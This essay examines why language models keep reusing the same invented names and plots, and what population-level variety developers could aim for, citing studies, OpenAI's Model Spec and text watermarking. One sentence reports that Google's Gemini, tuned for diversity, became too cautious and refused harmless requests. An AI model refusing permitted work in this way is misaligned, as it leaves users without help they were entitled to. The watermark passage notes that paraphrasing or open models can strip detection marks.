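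Making names more varied doesn't require retraining the model. On the same story task, candidate sampling with a strict limit cut Gemma 3 27B's collisions from 9.1% to 0.4%, while the FTPO version reduced them only to 4.4%. Candidate sampling also worked on models whose weights are private, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano.

An even simpler method, not among the eight strategies, would be for a program to draw a name at random from a civil register, filtered by the character's country and year of birth, and add it to the prompt. Each name would then appear about as often as it does among real people, and the prompt would be only a few words longer.

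Somebody still has to set these methods up. A user who types "Write a story" into a chatbot will not keep a running count of names. The company that runs the chatbot could do it for them, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out for rewritten prompts, but it would pay for the extra tokens on every story. Retraining costs more at the start and nothing per story, so it may be the better choice for a widely used model, though the other methods also work.

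Plots are harder to vary than names. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues removed the pictograms from the prompt, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.27 to 0.31 and the share of near-duplicates rose from 38% to 71%, regardless of the characters' names. The pictograms had added variety from outside the model, much as a random name from a register does. It is unknown whether training could replace them, because DivPO's gains on whole stories were small and FTPO targets particular phrases.

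## What should a model supply when the choice is open?

Programs can already vary names at modest cost, so whether a developer ought to do it is mostly a question of values. The case for correction has three premises:

1. A stock name costs the person who receives it very little.
2. When millions of people receive the same few details, they lose variety together.
3. Users can't see the repetition from inside their own conversations, and only the company that runs the model can change what everyone gets by default.

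Outsiders can detect the pattern too, as Voss did with 900 requests, but they can't fix it for anyone else.

### What many users lose together

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for either one story idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to up to five raised them by 8.1%.

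The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and by 0.72 with up to five. These increases are small on the full scale but larger relative to the scores of the unaided stories, which spanned only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

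Later work supports this. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI help improved people's creative performance by about 0.27 standard deviations but reduced the diversity of their ideas by about 0.86. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a study by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as GPT-4's did.

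Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared newer models with people on three tasks: very short stories, slogans for a smartphone, and unusual uses for common objects. If κ_A is the average similarity of two model answers and κ_H that of two human answers, their diversity ratio is

ρ = (1 − κ_A) / (1 − κ_H),

which is 1 when the model is as varied as people. For stories, ρ was 0.37 for GPT-5.4, 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All nine combinations of model and task fell below 1.

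They also estimate what this costs a writer when X other people use the same model:

C = γ(1 − exp(−XΔ)),

where γ is the value of being distinctive and Δ is κ_A − κ_H, or zero if that is negative. With ten other users, the writer loses between 73% and 96% of γ, depending on the model and task.

Those percentages are not reliable. The formula treats Δ as the chance that one other user's text makes the writer's own redundant, but a difference in average similarity is not a probability. If Δ is above zero, the loss becomes total once enough people use the model. With a million users, a Δ of 0.00001 would be enough. For the unusual-uses task, Azad and Baten also counted how often two answers named the same use, which does give a probability. Claude's ratio was 0.72 by that count, compared with 0.31 for similarity of meaning. The models still repeated themselves more than people did, but by much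 less than the similarity scores suggested.

Average similarity can also rise without anything being lost. If 1,000 people write stories unaided and a chatbot helps another 9,000 who would otherwise have written nothing, two typical stories will be more alike, but the first 1,000 stories still exist. None of these experiments could detect this effect, because every participant had to produce something.

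The evidence also covers ideas and plots, which are harder to vary than names, so fixing names alone would restore only a small part of the variety lost across texts.

### Whether users can ask for variety themselves

One reply is that anyone who wants an unusual name can ask for one or think of one. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that people can think of their own. In the study, chains of contributors planned, wrote, reviewed and revised stories. All-AI chains produced stories that readers rated as more creative than those from all-human chains, but less diverse.

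When one person planned the stories and AI agents did everything afterwards, the stories were rated as creative as AI-only stories and were more varied. When a person made the revisions instead, the stories were also more varied but were rated less creative. The AI agents tended to keep and elaborate what was already in a story, whereas people more often removed or transformed it. A user who decides at the start who the lighthouse keeper is can therefore expect the AI to keep that choice.

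But Li and colleagues had assigned those people to plan, and many chatbot users ask for a story because they have no plan. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, 88% of the writers who could request an idea did so. Allowing writers five ideas instead of one hardly reduced the similarity of their stories.

Asking for something less common doesn't reliably work either, as Mozo Quesada and colleagues found when they told models to avoid clichéd names. Most users also have no reason to ask.

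The reply does show that correction should change only the default. A novelist who wants a developer called Marcus Chen can still ask for one, so a more varied default doesn't restrict users who know what they want.

### Four possible targets

"More varied" is not a complete instruction, because a developer also has to decide how often each option should appear.

| Target | How often a name appears | Main difficulty |
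|---|---|---|
| Real-world frequencies | As often as in a real population | Somebody must choose the population |
| Frequencies in human writing | As often as human authors use it | Authors' habits and stereotypes come with it |
| An even spread | As often as every other name on a list | The result depends on the list |
| The user's purpose | As often as the task requires | The model has to guess the purpose |

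A model that matches real-world frequencies still has to choose which population to match, so the method isn't neutral. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a country's people and 2% of its surgeons. Both figures are accurate, but giving 2% of fictional surgeons names from that group would reproduce an existing inequality, and giving 10% would misdescribe the profession.

A model that matched human writing would still repeat some details. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, "time is a river" is one of the oldest metaphors and goes back to Heraclitus, so a model that keeps using it may be imitating people faithfully. Recent human writing is also a doubtful standard, since some of it contains names that came from chatbots.

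An even spread is easy to define but usually gives strange results. As many characters would come from Tuvalu as from India if a model chose evenly among the world's countries. If it chose evenly among all the names in the American register since 1880, most characters would have names that hardly anyone uses.

### Five requests

A **simulated survey panel** should clearly match real-world frequencies. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30% of a town's residents oppose a new road, 30% of the simulated residents should oppose it too.

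A panel should match the population's percentages and the relationships between answers, as well as its amount of variety. A panel that splits 70 to 30 has the same collision probability, 0.58, as one that splits 30 to 70, so a researcher who checked only that number could miss a reversed majority. A panel can also match the percentages on each question but get the relationships wrong. Suppose half of a population own their homes, half support a property tax, and no owner supports it. A model that drew the two answers independently would match both percentages but make a quarter of the panel tax-supporting owners. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by Bisbee and colleagues that found synthetic surveys matched the totals but not the relationships between answers.

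Sorensen and colleagues are more cautious about using this target elsewhere. A model that copies a population also repeats its common but harmful opinions. They ask whose answers a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, and note that for many open questions nobody knows how often people give each answer. For example, nobody knows how often people would choose each name for a fictional software developer.

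**A novelist's character.** Real-world name frequencies are a poor guide to naming the characters in a single book. If a program drew the names for a Spanish novel with 20 characters from the civil register, there would be a 72% chance of at least two Marías. Novelists avoid repeating names because readers would confuse the characters. The names in human-written fiction are a better guide, adjusted for the book's place and period.

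The model could also leave the choice to the novelist. Sorensen and colleagues use the term Overton pluralism for a model that presents the whole range of reasonable answers instead of picking one. No list can hold every reasonable name, but the model could offer ten different names, as long as other novelists get different lists.

In a teacher's word problem, a child's name should be easy to read and should not distract from the arithmetic. If the model draws names in proportion to the population, most worksheets will leave out any given small group. For example, a group that makes up 2% of the population would be missing from nearly four in five worksheets with 12 names. A teacher might reasonably prefer a more even mix, or use the names of the children in the class. The roles need as much attention as the names, since a worksheet with a balanced mix of names can still show Maria making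 all the mistakes.

In a medical training case, the patient's name is filler, but age, sex and ancestry can be clinical evidence. GPT-4's vignettes exaggerated real differences between groups of patients. Using real frequencies could correct this and is right for teaching how common a disease is, but it can leave students without practice on rare patients. About 1% of people with breast cancer are men, so a set of 20 cases drawn at that rate would include no men 82% of the time. An even split would suggest that the disease is as common in men as in women. An instructor can deliberately include one man and tell students that the set is not a random sample.

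**A legal template.** Varying the names in a template has no benefit, and a realistic name is risky because somebody may forget to replace it. In the same way, site owners could accidentally publish the website testimonial credited to Elena Vasquez. "Jane Doe" is better because it is obviously filler, and using it every time makes it easier to find and replace. In an American court filing, though, "Jane Doe" can also stand for a real person whose identity is secret or unknown, so a blank marked "[tenant's name]" is safer there.

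The user's purpose is the only target that suits all five requests, because it determines which of the other targets to use, if any. It is also the hardest to automate, because a model can infer little about the user's purpose from a prompt such as "Write a story".

### When one target is applied to everything

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating images of people. Users had posted its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943 and of American founding fathers who were not white. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

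The aim was reasonable for a request such as "a doctor", where a model might otherwise draw a white man every time. The mistake was pursuing it regardless of the rest of the prompt. A developer who picked every character's surname from one worldwide list would make the same mistake.

The target therefore has to depend on context, and developers need to test for too much variety as well as too little. A suitable test would include prompts where the answers should vary widely, such as a present-day doctor, and prompts where they should hardly vary, such as a German soldier in 1943. The faulty image generator would have scored highly on a test that measured only variety.

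### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec is a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) deals with several kinds of invented or assumed detail:

| Request | What the document recommends |
|---|---|
| Official statistics for a satirical article | Invent them, since the user does not expect the truth |
| Questions to ask "my nurse" | Do not assume that the nurse is a woman |
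| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and say so |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about him before writing a generic card |

The satire example supports the distinction between fiction and false fact, and the nurse example rules out one stereotype. The other two examples follow a general rule, which is to compare the harm of a wrong assumption with the inconvenience of a question. By that rule, a model should usually supply a character's name without asking, because the user can change it in seconds.

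Each of the four examples covers a single conversation, so a model could follow all of them and still call every developer Marcus Chen. Other parts of the document are also relevant. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists headings from an earlier version, including "Uphold fairness" and "Be Creative", the second only as a guideline. OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions changes on false premises, teenagers and the limits of a model's abilities, but none on variety or invented names.

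A rule for the whole population of users would need a different form, such as a limit on the share of stories from the same open prompt that can use any one name. The company could check this by sampling the model before release. Azad and Baten found that 50 answers per prompt were enough for a stable estimate of average similarity, so such a check would take little computing.

### The clue that varied names would remove

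If developers got models to vary the names they choose, fact-checkers would lose a clue that a page is fabricated. Brzozowski and Chung describe a website that was once a genuine Spanish-language resource on volcanoes. Its team page now presents Dr Elena Vasquez, who supposedly spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo, and Dr Marcus Chen, a veteran of eleven eruptions. The site's age and history would reassure a careful reader, but anyone who knows that both are stock AI names would recognise the page as fake. If the model had drawn two names from a register, the page would look more credible.

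This benefit is temporary, since the names change between model versions and a forger can easily replace them. The clue also casts suspicion on real people called Elena Vasquez. Varied names would spread that suspicion thinly over many people, but would make an invented expert more likely to share a name with a real specialist in the field.

A deliberate watermark can do the same job better. In the kind that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the software uses the preceding text and a secret rule to pick out, say, half of the vocabulary before each token, then slightly raises the scores of those tokens. Anyone who knows the rule can count the favoured tokens later. They should make up about 50% of human text. If they make up 70% of a 300-token article, the odds against chance are far above a billion to one. In a 60-token staff biography, human text would reach 70% by chance about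 once in 700 texts, which would produce too many false positives in a search of the web.

More varied names would help such a watermark, which can only influence open choices. Suppose the software multiplies the weight of favoured tokens by 7.4. If a hundred first names are equally likely and half are favoured, the model picks a favoured one 88% of the time. If Marcus has 97% of the probability, the model nearly always writes Marcus whether or not the name is favoured, so on average it picks a favoured name only about 55% of the time. Mode collapse therefore weakens the watermark, although the repeated names it produces are also a clue that a model wrote the text.

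Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the watermark, and thorough paraphrasing can remove it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses some of these gaps by requiring providers to mark synthetic text in a machine-readable way. It also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The Act set both duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later date for marking by systems already on the market. Disclosure also depends on honest publishers, and a spam site that invents a hospital director is unlikely to disclose that its text is AI-generated.

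The conflict between variety and detection is sharpest in text that readers will take as fact, where an invented expert doesn't belong under any name. OpenAI's document says models should not mislead users or third parties, which would cover the readers of a news article. If a user asks for a magazine article about sleep without saying what it is for, the model can write "[quotation from a sleep researcher]" and offer to invent one if the piece is fiction. This delays a user who wanted fiction by a few seconds, but it means that a user who meant to publish the article has to find a real researcher or deliberately make one up.
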